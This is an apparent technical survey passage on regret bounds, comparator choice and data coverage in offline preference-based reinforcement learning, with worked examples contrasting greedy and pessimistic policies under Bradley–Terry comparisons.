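# Regret in offline preference-based learning: comparator policies and data coverage

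## Regret, comparator policies and data coverage

Offline preference-based learning trains a decision-making system on comparisons that people or other AI models have already made. Each record in the dataset holds two examples of behaviour and a label marking the better one, and the developer cannot collect more records. For a language model, the two behaviours are usually answers to the same prompt, and for a robot they are recordings of the same task. The method suits problems where nobody can define a good numerical score but a judge can tell which of two attempts went better. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) gives the cost and delay of human feedback as the reason to study the offline version.

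Theorists usually evaluate a trained policy by its regret, which is how much worse it performs than a chosen comparator policy. The upper bound they can prove on regret depends on the comparator and on how much of its behaviour appears in the data.

### Policies, trajectories and compared pairs

A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of choosing each available action in each state. Running a policy for H steps produces a trajectory τ = (s₁, a₁, …, s_H, a_H), the sequence of states and actions. A language model is also a policy, where each action can be a word fragment or, more simply, the whole response, in which case H = 1.

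The true reward r*(τ) measures how good a trajectory is. Many papers take it to be a sum of rewards for single steps. Zhan and colleagues allow any bounded function of the whole trajectory, since common measures of text quality apply to the whole text. The value of a policy is its expected true reward,

J(π) = E[r*(τ)], with τ drawn by running π.

The learner observes only n records (τ⁰, τ¹, y), not r* itself. The label y is 1 if the judge preferred τ¹ and 0 otherwise. The trajectories come from a behaviour distribution μ, which might be an older policy or a mixture of several. *Toward Conservative Planning from Human-AI Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) draws both trajectories in a pair from μ, while Zhan and colleagues allow each its own distribution.

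Something has to connect the labels to the reward, and the usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(τ¹ preferred to τ⁰) = σ(r*(τ¹) − r*(τ⁰)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

A Bradley–Terry judge is equally likely to prefer either of two responses with equal rewards, and more likely to prefer the higher-reward response as the gap grows. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 0, 1 and 1.5, and μ produces them with probabilities 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. The judge prefers B to A 73% of the time, C to B 62% and C to A 82%.

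Zhan and colleagues, like Wang and Zhou, allow other increasing functions in place of σ. Their bounds include a factor κ, which is one divided by the smallest slope of that function over the possible reward gaps. With σ, κ is about 6.7 for gaps of up to 1.5 and about 22,000 for gaps of up to 10. It grows because judges facing a large gap nearly always give the same answer, so their answers provide little information about the gap's size.

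### Comparisons reveal only differences in reward

Adding 10 to the reward of every response in the example doesn't change the gaps between rewards, so it doesn't change any preference probability. No number of comparisons can therefore distinguish the rewards (0, 1, 1.5) from (10, 11, 11.5). Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pointwise or Pairwise* that the amount added can even differ from prompt to prompt without changing any Bradley–Terry probability, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt.

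Comparisons alone therefore cannot determine J(π̂), the value of the learned policy. They can help estimate J(π) − J(π̂) when both policies face the same prompts, because any constant added to all of a prompt's rewards changes both values equally and cancels. Regret is such a difference. The same fact explains a step that recurs in the algorithms. Zhan and colleagues subtract the expected reward of a fixed reference distribution before they evaluate a policy, because their data limit the error in r(τ¹) − r(τ⁰) but not the error in r(τ) alone.

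The Bradley–Terry model lets the learner recover the size of reward differences because judges' choices are noisy. A win rate of 73% corresponds to a reward gap of 1. Without this noise, B would always beat A, C would always beat B, and the records would show only the order of the rewards. That order is not enough to rank "always give B" against "toss a coin between A and C". Their values are 1 and 0.75 under the true rewards, but some other rewards in the same order would reverse the ranking.

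### Regret and the choice of comparator

The regret of a learned policy π̂ is

J(comparator) − J(π̂).

The policy π̂ matches the comparator when its regret is zero and surpasses it when its regret is negative. Wang and Zhou seek a policy whose regret is at most some small ε against a comparator that it should "match or surpass". They say they "abuse notation" by calling this quantity regret, and many other papers call it suboptimality.

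If the learned policy always gives B, its regret is −1 against a policy that always gives A, 0 against one that always gives B, and 0.5 against one that always gives C. Its regret is −0.595 against the behaviour distribution, whose value is 0.39 × 1 + 0.01 × 1.5 = 0.405. A reported regret therefore means little without knowing the comparator.

The most demanding comparator is the optimal policy. Lee and colleagues use it in their definition of offline regret, which therefore can never be negative. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, use the best policy within a chosen class. Zero regret then shows only that no policy in the class does better, and even the best policy in the class may be poor.

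The behaviour distribution is a less demanding comparator, but often the one that matters to someone replacing a system already in use. A guarantee that π̂ is no worse than the behaviour distribution, up to a stated error, is called safe policy improvement.

Another comparator, between these, is the best policy that the data represent well. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, a survey of learning from recorded rewards, state their theorems for any comparator the reader chooses. The results can therefore still be informative when the data miss the optimal policy, because the reader can choose a good policy that the data do represent. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that their algorithm outperforms the behaviour policy over a wide range of settings and, with well-chosen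 settings, also competes with the best policy the data cover. Both papers assume numerical rewards rather than comparisons.

Regret against one comparator converts easily into regret against another:

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − J(comparator)] + [J(comparator) − J(π̂)].

Here π* is the optimal policy. A theorem about the comparator limits the second bracket, and the first is the amount by which the comparator falls short of π*. The same arithmetic can prove that a policy beats a baseline, even though most theorems give a positive regret bound, which by itself shows only that the policy nearly matches the comparator. Suppose a theorem limits the regret against always-B to 0.2. Always-B beats the behaviour distribution by 0.595, so the regret against the behaviour distribution is at most 0.2 − 0.595 = −0.395, which means the policy beats it by at least 0.395.

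### Two other quantities called regret

In online learning the learner acts, observes what happens, and acts again. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, define regret there as a running total over T rounds,

Σ [J(π*) − J(π⁽ᵗ⁾)], summed over t = 1, …, T,

where π⁽ᵗ⁾ is the policy in round t. The total charges the learner for every poor policy that it tried along the way. An offline learner tries nothing and delivers one policy, so it has a single gap to account for.

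Online regret is a total over T rounds, so growth like √T is a good result because the average gap per round shrinks like 1/√T. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves a stronger result for online preference learning, where the total can stay below a fixed constant for every T under assumptions that include bounded rewards. Offline regret is the gap of a single policy, so if it stays at a positive constant as the data grow, the shortfall is permanent. Online regret can be converted to offline regret by choosing one of the T policies at random, since the expected gap of that choice is the total divided by T. *OPRIDE* (2026) uses this conversion to turn a bound on online preference regret into a bound on the suboptimality of an averaged policy.

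The other use of the word concerns how people judge. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people prefer the stretch of behaviour that falls less far short of the best available decisions. They define the regret of a stretch as

Σ [V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)],

where V*(s) is the expected reward of playing optimally from state s, and Q*(s, a) is the expected reward of taking action a first and playing optimally afterwards. Their model keeps the logistic function but feeds it the difference in this regret instead of the difference in summed reward. In one of their examples every step costs a point and both stretches last two steps. Summed reward is −2 for each and predicts a coin flip. One stretch consists only of optimal moves and the other only of suboptimal ones, so the regret model favours the first.

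Knox and colleagues collected human preferences in a grid-world task and found that their regret-based model predicted those preferences better than summed reward did. The model requires evaluators to know a lot. *SP3O* (2026) states as its main assumption that they know, or can estimate, how much each action gains or loses relative to optimal play. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models and warns in a footnote that its "regret" differs from online regret.

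This kind of regret is part of an assumption about how the labels are generated, whereas the regret of a learned policy measures how well the learner used them. The judge's regret also cannot be negative. As *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) explains, it is zero for an optimal segment and positive for a suboptimal one. The two regrets are equal in expectation, since averaging the shortfall above over complete trajectories of π̂ gives exactly J(π*) − J(π̂). For single responses to a prompt, both models of judgement predict the same preferences. For example, responses A, B and C have judge's regrets of 1.5, 0.5 and 0, which differ by the same amounts as their rewards.

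### Coverage and the density ratio

Coverage describes how well the dataset represents what a given policy would do. The simplest measure is the largest ratio between the policy's probability of a trajectory and the data's probability of it,

C(π) = max over τ of π(τ)/μ(τ),

where π(τ) stands for the probability that running π produces τ. This number is a concentrability coefficient. Jiang and Xie count 0/0 as zero and a positive number over zero as infinite, so a policy that does anything the data could never contain has an infinite coefficient. The coefficient is never below 1, and it equals 1 only when the policy reproduces the behaviour distribution. For a policy that always gives one particular response, it is one divided by that response's probability under μ.

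| Comparator | Value | Regret of always-B | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour distribution | 0.405 | −0.595 | 1 |
| Always A | 0 | −1 | 1.7 |
| Always B | 1 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Always C | 1.5 | 0.5 | 100 |

In this example, the data cover the best comparator worst. Out of 1,000 pairs of independently drawn responses, about 468 contain A and B, and about 512 contain the same response twice and so carry no information. Only about 20 compare C with another response, 12 with A and 8 with B. If exactly eight pairs compare C with B, the probability that B wins most of them is about one in seven, although C is the better response. With only 100 pairs, there is a 14% chance that none of them compares C with another response.

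Proofs use the ratio to bound the error of the learner's reward estimate under a policy by its error on the data. Suppose the estimate has a mean squared error of ε² under μ. A policy with coefficient C gives each trajectory at most C times the weight that μ gives it, so the mean squared error under that policy is at most Cε².

Lee and colleagues give a sharper version for problems with one action. For each prompt, they first subtract the error's average under μ from the error, which loses nothing because only differences matter. If the remaining error has root-mean-square size γ under μ, then with a single prompt its size on response a is at most γ√(1/μ(a) − 1). With γ = 0.1 in the example, the limits are 0.08 for A, 0.13 for B and 1.0 for C. A reward estimate that looks accurate on the data may therefore misjudge C by twice the true gap between C and B.

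Single-policy coverage means the coefficient of one policy, the comparator, is finite and preferably small. All-policy coverage requires this for every policy the learner might output. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) defines the all-policy coefficient as the largest coefficient in the policy class. If the class contains all three constant policies, this coefficient is 100, even if the goal is only to match always-B.

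In longer tasks the requirement can become hopeless. Jiang and Xie describe a task shaped like a branching tree, in which each sequence of actions leads to its own end point. With two actions and 20 steps there are about a million paths, and the all-policy coefficient is at least that large whatever the data distribution. (In tasks with several steps one may take the ratio over whole trajectories, as here, or over single states and actions, which never gives a larger number.)

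*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), reporting work by Rashidinejad and colleagues, states that when the coefficient is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee a result better than the behaviour policy. This is a worst-case statement, and it limits a learner when the data contain no information about the missing behaviour. If rewards depend on features that different behaviours share, a learner can infer something about a response it has never seen. Jiang and Xie show that a measure based on feature directions can stay finite even when the density ratio is infinite.

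*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for offline learning from rewards: a coefficient below 30 indicates reasonable coverage, one from 30 to 100 warrants caution, and one above 100 means the data do not support improving the policy. These cut-offs do not account for dataset size. Always-C has a coefficient of 100 with either 1,000 pairs or a million, but a million pairs include about 20,000 that compare C with another response.

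### How a guarantee reads

The typical theorem has this form: with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(comparator) − J(π̂) ≤ (coverage coefficient) × (an error that shrinks as n grows).

The probability refers to the draw of the dataset, which may turn out unrepresentative. In the main theorem of Zhan and colleagues the right-hand side is

C κ √(c log(N/δ)/n).

N measures the size of the class of reward functions that the learner searches, which must contain the true reward. For rewards linear in d features, log N grows roughly in proportion to d. The failure probability δ appears inside the logarithm, so reducing it requires few extra comparisons. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. The constant c is unspecified, so the theorem shows how regret scales but does not give a numerical bound for any real dataset.

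The refined coefficient C in that bound is at most the square root of the density ratio when the reference distribution is one of the data distributions. So in the worst case, the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the density ratio, and matching always-C takes about 39 times as many comparisons as matching always-B.

For numerical scores, Ren and Xie obtain a bound of order H²√(C/n), where C is the density ratio over single states and actions. They show that the bound depends on H, C and n in the same way when the data are comparisons of trajectories. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on the order H²/√n for numerical scores, even when C is at most 2.

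Whether a bound contains the comparator's own coefficient or the all-policy one depends on the algorithm. In the paired results of both Jiang and Xie and Lee and colleagues, the bound contains the all-policy coefficient when the algorithm uses its best estimate directly, and the comparator's when the algorithm is pessimistic, meaning that it ranks policies by a cautious estimate of their value. The pessimistic bound of Lee and colleagues is 2γ√(C − 1), where C is the comparator's coefficient. They state it for the optimal policy, but their proof works for any fixed comparator. We can therefore bound regret against always-C by bounding regret against always-B and adding 0.5, the amount by which response C is better than response B. With γ = 0.1, this gives 0.75, while the direct bound for always-C is 1.99, which is vacuous because the best and worst responses differ by only 1.5. The direct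 bound is the smaller of the two once γ falls below about 0.03.

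## Linear rewards and the failure of the greedy policy

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) analysed rewards that are linear in known features, a simple case that still resembles language model training. They found that as data accumulate, a reward estimate can become accurate on the compared pairs while the regret of the greedy policy, which maximizes that estimate, stays the same. A pessimistic policy built from the same estimate avoids this failure. Most later guarantees for offline preference-based learning use some version of their argument.

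### Fitting a linear reward

Each prompt s and response a has a feature vector φ(s, a) of d numbers, and the true reward is a weighted sum of them,

r*(s, a) = θ* · φ(s, a),

with unknown weights θ*. In a language model, the features can be the numbers that enter the final layer, so that the learner fits only that layer. Zhu and colleagues hold the features fixed, although they note that in InstructGPT, the OpenAI model they use as their example, reward training could change the features too. They also assume that feature vectors have length at most L and weight vectors length at most M.

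For a compared pair, let x = φ(s, a¹) − φ(s, a⁰) be the difference in features. A Bradley–Terry judge prefers a¹ with probability σ(θ* · x). The learner chooses the weights θ̂ that make the observed labels most probable (the maximum likelihood estimate). The greedy policy then answers each prompt s with the response a that has the highest θ̂ · φ(s, a).

How accurate θ̂ is depends on which differences appear in the data. The covariance matrix of the feature differences,

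Σ = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ,

gives a way to measure this. For any vector u, define ‖u‖_Σ as the square root of uᵀΣu, which is the root-mean-square value of u · xᵢ over the dataset. Then ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ is the typical error in the predicted reward gap on the pairs that the judge saw. With probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ c κ √((d + log(1/δ))/n),

where c is an unspecified constant and κ is again one divided by the smallest slope of σ, here over gaps of up to 2LM.

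The proof bounds the distance between the minimum of the loss and the true weights θ* by roughly the size of the gradient at θ* divided by the curvature of the loss. The gradient at θ* comes only from the randomness of the labels, and averaging over n pairs reduces it to about √(d/n). The curvature is at least 1/κ along every direction in which the compared responses differ.

This bound leaves the weights uncertain in some directions. If a direction u is perpendicular to every xᵢ, then ‖u‖_Σ = 0, and adding any multiple of u to the weights changes neither the fit nor the measured error. The problem is nearly as bad when only one pair in n differs along u, because a fixed error along u then adds only about 1/√n to the norm, which is the same order as the bound. The estimate can therefore satisfy the bound for every n and still be badly wrong about u.

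### A covered optimum that the greedy policy misses

Zhu and colleagues construct a problem of exactly this kind, with one prompt, four responses and θ* = (−1, 0.1, 0.9).

| Response | Features | True reward | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | θ̂₁ + θ̂₂ |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | θ̂₁ |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | θ̂₂ |

The dataset has n − 1 comparisons of a₁ with a₂ and a single comparison of a₂ with a₃. The best response, a₄, never appears, so its density ratio is infinite. The data still cover a₄ in terms of features, because the feature vectors of a₁ and a₂ differ by (0, 1, 0), which is the feature vector of a₄. Every comparison of a₁ with a₂ therefore also provides information about how a₄ compares with a₃.

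Only the single comparison of a₂ with a₃ provides evidence about the first weight. Although a₂ is worse by one point, the judge prefers it with probability σ(−1), or about 0.27. When that happens, the likelihood rises with θ̂₁, so the fitted θ̂₁ is positive. Then a₁ scores higher than a₄ and a₂ scores higher than a₃, so the greedy policy chooses a₁ or a₂, with a regret of 1 or 1.1. Collecting more pairs doesn't help, because they all compare a₁ with a₂.

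The theorem states that the expected regret of the greedy policy is at least 0.1 for every n above 1. This bound is conservative because the proof multiplies 0.26 by 0.5 to allow for unusual results among the comparisons of a₁ with a₂. Such results can prevent θ̂₁ from being positive only when a₁ wins so often that the limit on the length of θ̂ forces θ̂₁ down, and the probability of this is at most about 2%. The expected regret is therefore at least 0.26.

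The following inequality shows what went wrong. Let φ̄_π be the average feature vector of the responses that π gives. Because the greedy policy π̂ has the highest fitted value,

J(comparator) − J(π̂) ≤ ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ × ‖φ̄_comparator − φ̄_π̂‖_Σ⁻¹.

The last norm uses the inverse of Σ, so it is large when the two policies differ along rarely compared directions. For a₄ and a₁ it equals √n, which cancels the 1/√n in the estimation error. Greedy regret thus depends on how well the data cover both the learned policy and the comparator. Since the learned policy isn't known in advance, a guarantee for the greedy policy has to assume all-policy coverage.

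Zhu and colleagues also simulated this problem with between 10 and 500 comparisons, 100 times for each sample size. With more comparisons, the estimation error in the Σ norm shrank and the pessimistic policy's regret fell towards zero, but the greedy policy still performed badly. They had built this problem for the proof, so the result doesn't indicate how often greedy policies fail in practice.

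The problem is also somewhat artificial, because only one pair compares a₂ with a₃, however large n becomes. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, point out that for any fixed distribution of compared pairs, the maximum likelihood estimate converges to the true reward. They obtain a failure by letting the probability of the rare pair shrink like 1/n, and argue that this imitates problems with about as many parameters as comparisons. That seems a fair description of language, where a larger dataset contains new rare responses as well as more copies of the common ones. But the theorem doesn't show that the greedy policy fails on a fixed problem with unlimited data.

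### The pessimistic policy

The pessimistic policy starts from the same θ̂ but allows for the directions in which it may be wrong. Zhu and colleagues define it in four steps:

1. Fit θ̂ by maximum likelihood.
2. Form the confidence set of all permitted weights θ with ‖θ − θ̂‖_(Σ+λI) ≤ β, where β = c √(κ²(d + log(1/δ))/n + λM²).
3. For each policy π, compute the worst-case value Ĵ(π), which is the smallest value of θ · (φ̄_π − v) over the confidence set.
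4. Choose the policy with the highest Ĵ(π).

The confidence set is an ellipsoid centred on θ̂, short along directions that the data compare often and long along the others. The small positive number λ keeps it finite when the data miss a direction completely. If the length limit M doesn't cut into the ellipsoid, the worst-case value is

Ĵ(π) = θ̂ · (φ̄_π − v) − β ‖φ̄_π − v‖_(Σ+λI)⁻¹.

The pessimistic estimate of a policy's value is its fitted value minus a penalty for poor coverage. The penalty depends on the policy's average features, so the data need to cover the direction of that average, not the policy's response to every prompt.

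The reference vector v is needed because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Suppose two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Their difference is (0, 1), so the data contain no information about the first weight, and without v the penalty for the response (1, 1) grows without limit as λ shrinks. But the first weight adds the same amount to both rewards, so it cannot affect the choice between the responses. Setting v = (1, 0) removes the first feature from the penalty, and the coverage term for (1, 1) is then at most 1.

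The regret bound follows from a short chain of inequalities. Suppose the confidence set contains θ*, which has probability at least 1 − δ. The true value of the learned policy, measured relative to v, is then at least its worst-case value. That is at least the comparator's worst-case value, because the learner chose the policy with the highest one. In symbols,

J(π̂) − θ* · v ≥ Ĵ(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(comparator).

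The regret is therefore no more than the amount by which Ĵ understates the comparator's value. Both θ* and the worst-case weights are within β of θ̂, so this amount is at most

2β ‖φ̄_comparator − v‖_(Σ+λI)⁻¹.

For fixed κ and suitable λ, the bound is of order √(d/n) times the comparator's coverage term. It no longer depends on how well the data cover the learned policy, because the penalty offsets overestimates of poorly covered policies. The comparator's coverage remains in the bound because the penalty may also make the learner pass over a good policy that the data cover poorly. Zhu and colleagues state the theorem for the optimal policy and note that it also holds for any other comparator.

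In the four-response problem with v = 0, the worst-case value of a₃ is exactly 0. Whenever the confidence set contains θ*, the worst-case values of a₁ and a₂ are at most −0.9 and −1. The pessimistic policy therefore chooses either a₃, with a regret of 0.1, or a₄, with a regret of 0, regardless of the outcome of the single comparison between a₂ and a₃. The coverage term for a₄ is √(n/(n − 1)), which is close to 1.

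If the comparator depends on a direction that the data do not cover at all, the bound stops shrinking. Zhu and colleagues recommend a λ proportional to 1/n, and with that choice the penalty along such a direction stays at a constant multiple of M as n grows.

Zhu and colleagues show that when the comparator is the optimal policy and its coverage term is at most Λ, every learner has regret of at least order Λ√(d/n) on some problem. This lower bound matches the upper bound's dependence on n, d and coverage, but not its dependence on κ. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves another lower bound that depends on coverage and dimension, for all methods that learn only from pairs sampled from a base policy.

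Jiang and Xie make the same argument for recorded numerical rewards, where the pessimistic learner picks the action with the highest lower confidence limit. They also show that maximizing worst-case value does not always minimize worst-case regret. Suppose one action is certain to give 0.5 and another gives something between 0 and 1. The pessimistic learner chooses the certain action, which could be 0.5 worse than the other. Choosing between them with a fair coin limits the expected regret to 0.25.

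### Three responses and fifty pairs

In this example, μ again produces the responses A, B and C with probabilities 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, but their true rewards are now 0, 1 and −1, which makes C the worst. Each response has its own weight, so comparing two of them provides no information about the third. In a dataset of 50 pairs, about one on average compares C with another response, and C wins such a pair with probability about 0.21. The chance that C appears in exactly one such pair and wins it is about 8%.

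In a typical dataset of this kind, 26 pairs contain the same response twice, B beats A in 17 of 23 comparisons, and C beats A in its only comparison. B's fitted reward exceeds A's by log(17/6), or about 1.04. C has no finite best-fitting reward, because the likelihood keeps rising as C's reward grows. If the weight vector is limited to length M = 2, the fit places C about 2.8 above A.

The greedy policy chooses C in either case. Its regret is 2 against always-B and 1.38 against the behaviour distribution, which has a value of 0.38. Training has therefore produced a policy much worse than the system that generated the data.

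For the pessimistic policy, take v to be the features of A, the most common response, and let λ be negligible. The worst-case values are:

| Policy | Fitted value relative to A | Penalty | Worst-case value if β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always B | 1.04 | 1.47β | 0.16 |
| Always C | 2.8 | 7.07β | −1.44 |

The policy chooses C when β is below about 0.31, B when β is between about 0.31 and 0.71, and A when β is larger. In this dataset, the confidence set contains the true rewards only if β is at least 0.54, so the policy never chooses C when the confidence set is valid.

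The theorem's β makes the pessimistic policy much too cautious for this problem. With M = 2, κ is about 57. Even if the unspecified constant c were 1, with δ = 0.05 the policy would typically keep choosing A until the dataset had about 41,000 pairs. The theorem shows how β should shrink as data accumulate, but a practitioner would have to find its size another way.

The choice of v matters too, because subtracting a constant vector can change which policy has the highest minimum value over many θ. Zhu and colleagues remark that the subtraction leaves the induced policy unchanged, but that is true only for a single θ. If v were the features of C in this example, always-C would have no penalty and a worst-case value of 0, while the other two policies would have negative worst-case values, so the pessimistic policy would choose C. The theorem would still hold, because the coverage term for always-B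 would rise from 1.47 to 7.2 and loosen the bound. Zhu and colleagues' rule of thumb is to set v to the most common feature vector in the data, which avoids the problem here.

There is also a 37% chance that none of the 50 pairs compares C with another response. Every reward for C then fits the data equally well, so the greedy choice depends on which fit the software happens to return. The pessimistic policy still does not choose C, because the penalty for C is very large.

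Zhu and colleagues later proposed iterative data smoothing, a remedy that doesn't require a confidence set. It gradually replaces the recorded labels with the probabilities that the model predicts. Pairs with many comparisons still determine the fitted rewards, while a single surprising label has little effect.

### The same contrast without linear features

Lee and colleagues compare greedy and pessimistic policies using probabilities under the behaviour distribution μ instead of feature directions. For a policy π that gives one response to each prompt, they define C(π) as the average over prompts of one divided by the probability of that response under μ. Their all-policy coefficient C∞ uses the least likely response that some reward function in the learner's class would rank first for each prompt.

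Their pessimistic bound from the previous section is 2√(C* − 1) γ, where C* is the coefficient of the optimal policy and γ is the error of the reward estimate. They prove a bound of 2√(C∞ − 1) γ for the greedy policy. In the three-response example, always-B is now optimal, so the pessimistic bound is 2.5γ. The greedy bound is 19.9γ, because some reward functions rank C first.

The pessimistic rule chooses the policy that maximizes

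(average fitted reward of π) − γ √(C(π) − 1).

If γ is 0.1, the rule prefers C to B only when the fitted reward of C is at least 0.87 higher. The proof uses only the size of the error, so the result also applies to rewards fitted from comparisons if their error has a known bound.

Lee and colleagues warn that the rule is difficult to use. Unlike the greedy policy, it requires the learner to know C(π) and γ. The learner can approximate the average fitted reward by sampling prompts, but computing C(π) requires the probabilities under μ, which may be unavailable if the responses came from an unknown mixture of systems. For one of their estimators, γ depends on how closely the best function in the class can approximate the true reward, which the learner doesn't know. A worst-case value for that approximation error would always be valid but could be too crude to be useful.

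The two bounds are in an appendix to a study of whether a learner with numerical scores should fit the scores themselves or the differences between scores for the same prompt. Fitting differences removes any error that affects all responses to a prompt equally. Lee and colleagues construct a problem in which such error leaves the greedy policy with constant regret if the learner fits scores. If the learner fits differences instead, the policy's regret is zero with a probability that approaches one as the number of prompts grows.

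With linear rewards, neither fitting scores nor fitting differences always does better. In one simulation, the behaviour policy rarely sampled responses with different true values for the same prompt. Fitting scores gave lower regret when there was no shared error, but fitting differences became better as that error grew. Comparisons within a prompt therefore provide little information when the behaviour policy nearly always gives equally good responses.

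Lee and colleagues also fitted linear rewards to the fixed internal features of a Llama language model, a setting close to the one Zhu and colleagues assume. They used 800 training prompts and scores from three existing reward models. Fitting differences gave lower regret for all three when each prompt had at least 64 scored responses, and with 512 responses it reduced regret by 9.7% to 24%. The theory and most of the experiments concern numerical scores and squared error, and Lee and colleagues leave Bradley–Terry comparisons to future work.

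### Rankings, neural networks and other greedy guarantees

Zhu and colleagues extend their results to judges who rank K responses. A learner can fit the probability of the whole ranking or split the ranking into K(K − 1)/2 pairs, as in InstructGPT. Both estimates converge in the Σ norm and give a good policy when the learner adds pessimism. Fitting the whole ranking uses the data more efficiently when there are many rankings, and it had the smaller error in simulations with K = 4 and K = 9. The greedy policy can still fail in this setting, because the four-response problem is the special case K = 2.

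*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves bounds for greedy algorithms when the objective also penalizes departure from a reference policy. The bounds contain an extra constant, but the algorithms don't need the heavy computation of an uncertainty term. This result is consistent with the four-response problem, where the objective has no such penalty and the greedy policy can put all its probability on one badly estimated response.

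Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their pessimistic algorithm may not be directly usable when the reward is a neural network. They suggest using existing conservative methods for offline learning, or a penalty that keeps the trained policy close to the original one. They say their analysis gives a theoretical reason for such penalties, but this is an argument by analogy, because their theorem covers only the ellipsoid method with fixed features.

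They do prove an error bound for smooth nonlinear rewards, but it contains a term that depends on how sharply the reward function curves as its parameters change. This term doesn't shrink as n grows, so for a curved reward function the bound never approaches zero. Zhan and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing the ellipsoid with the set of all reward functions that fit the labels nearly as well as the best one.

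## General reward models and guarantees against every covered policy

FREEHAND, the algorithm of Zhan and colleagues, applies pessimism to any class of reward functions, including neural networks, whereas the ellipsoid method needs rewards linear in fixed features. The policy from a single run has a regret bound against every comparator at once. The bound has no error term when the comparator is the reference distribution, which is normally the one that produced the data.

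### The algorithm

The learner starts with a class of candidate reward functions. Each candidate gives a whole trajectory a number between 0 and r_max, and the theory assumes that the true reward r* is one of them (realizability). For now, suppose the learner also knows how states respond to actions. It can then compute J_r(π), the expected reward of policy π under candidate r. FREEHAND has three steps:

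1. Find r̂, the candidate with the highest log-likelihood L(r), where L(r) is the log of the probability that r gives to the recorded labels.
2. Keep every candidate with L(r) ≥ L(r̂) − ζ. These candidates form the confidence set.
3. Choose the policy π̂ with the highest worst-case value W(π), which is the smallest value of J_r(π) − J_r(ν) over the confidence set. Here ν is a fixed reference distribution over trajectories.

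The slack ζ is c log(N/δ), where N is the size of the class. For a finite class, c = 1 is enough to keep the true reward in the set with probability 1 − δ. With 1,000 candidates and δ = 0.05, ζ is about 9.9, so the learner discards a candidate only if the best-fitting candidate makes the labels more than 20,000 times as probable. For an infinite class, N is the number of narrow bands needed to enclose all the preference probabilities the class can produce.

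The learner searches over policies that can depend on everything that has happened so far, because the reward is defined on the whole trajectory and the best next action may depend on earlier ones. The third step is computationally hard in general, and later work such as *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for tractable replacements.

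### Why the learner subtracts a reference value

To see what goes wrong without the subtraction, suppose the recorded pairs compare only responses A and B, and two candidates remain in the confidence set.

| Response | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 1, relative to A | Candidate 2, relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1.5 | 2 | −0.5 | 2 |

B scores one point above A under both candidates, so no number of comparisons between A and B can tell the candidates apart. Without the subtraction, always-B has a worst-case value of 1 and always-C has 1.5. The policy with the best worst case chooses C 80% of the time and B 20%. If candidate 1 is correct, this policy has a regret of 1.2 against always-B, even though the data cover always-B well.

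Candidate 2 lowers A and B by the same two points, which changes no recorded comparison but makes B's worst-case value lower than C's. Subtracting the value of A removes this shift. The worst-case values are then 1 for always-B and −0.5 for always-C, and always-B is the best choice even among mixtures.

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) uses the same technique for language models, subtracting a baseline policy's expected reward from a similar worst-case objective.

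### Coverage measured by errors in reward differences

For a candidate r, let e_r(τ) = r*(τ) − r(τ), the amount by which r undervalues trajectory τ. Zhan and colleagues define the coverage coefficient of a comparator π as the largest value, over all candidates, of

(E_π[e_r] − E_ν[e_r]) / √(E[(e_r(τ⁰) − e_r(τ¹))²]),

or zero if every such value is negative. In the denominator, τ⁰ comes from the first behaviour distribution μ₀ and τ¹ from the second, μ₁.

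The numerator is how much r undervalues the comparator relative to the reference, and the denominator is r's typical error on recorded pairs. A large coefficient C(π) means that some candidate can look accurate on the data and still badly undervalue the comparator. Overvaluing the comparator doesn't increase the coefficient, because a pessimistic learner passes over a good policy only when it undervalues that policy.

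If ν is μ₁, the coefficient is at most the square root of the trajectory density ratio, which is the largest value of π(τ)/μ₀(τ). The numerator is the average of e_r(τ⁰) − e_r(τ¹) with τ⁰ drawn from π and τ¹ from μ₁, and this average cannot exceed the root mean square over the same pairs. That mean square is at most the density ratio times the mean square with τ⁰ drawn from μ₀ instead, whose square root is the denominator. If ν is not μ₁, the bound would also need a density ratio between ν and μ₁.

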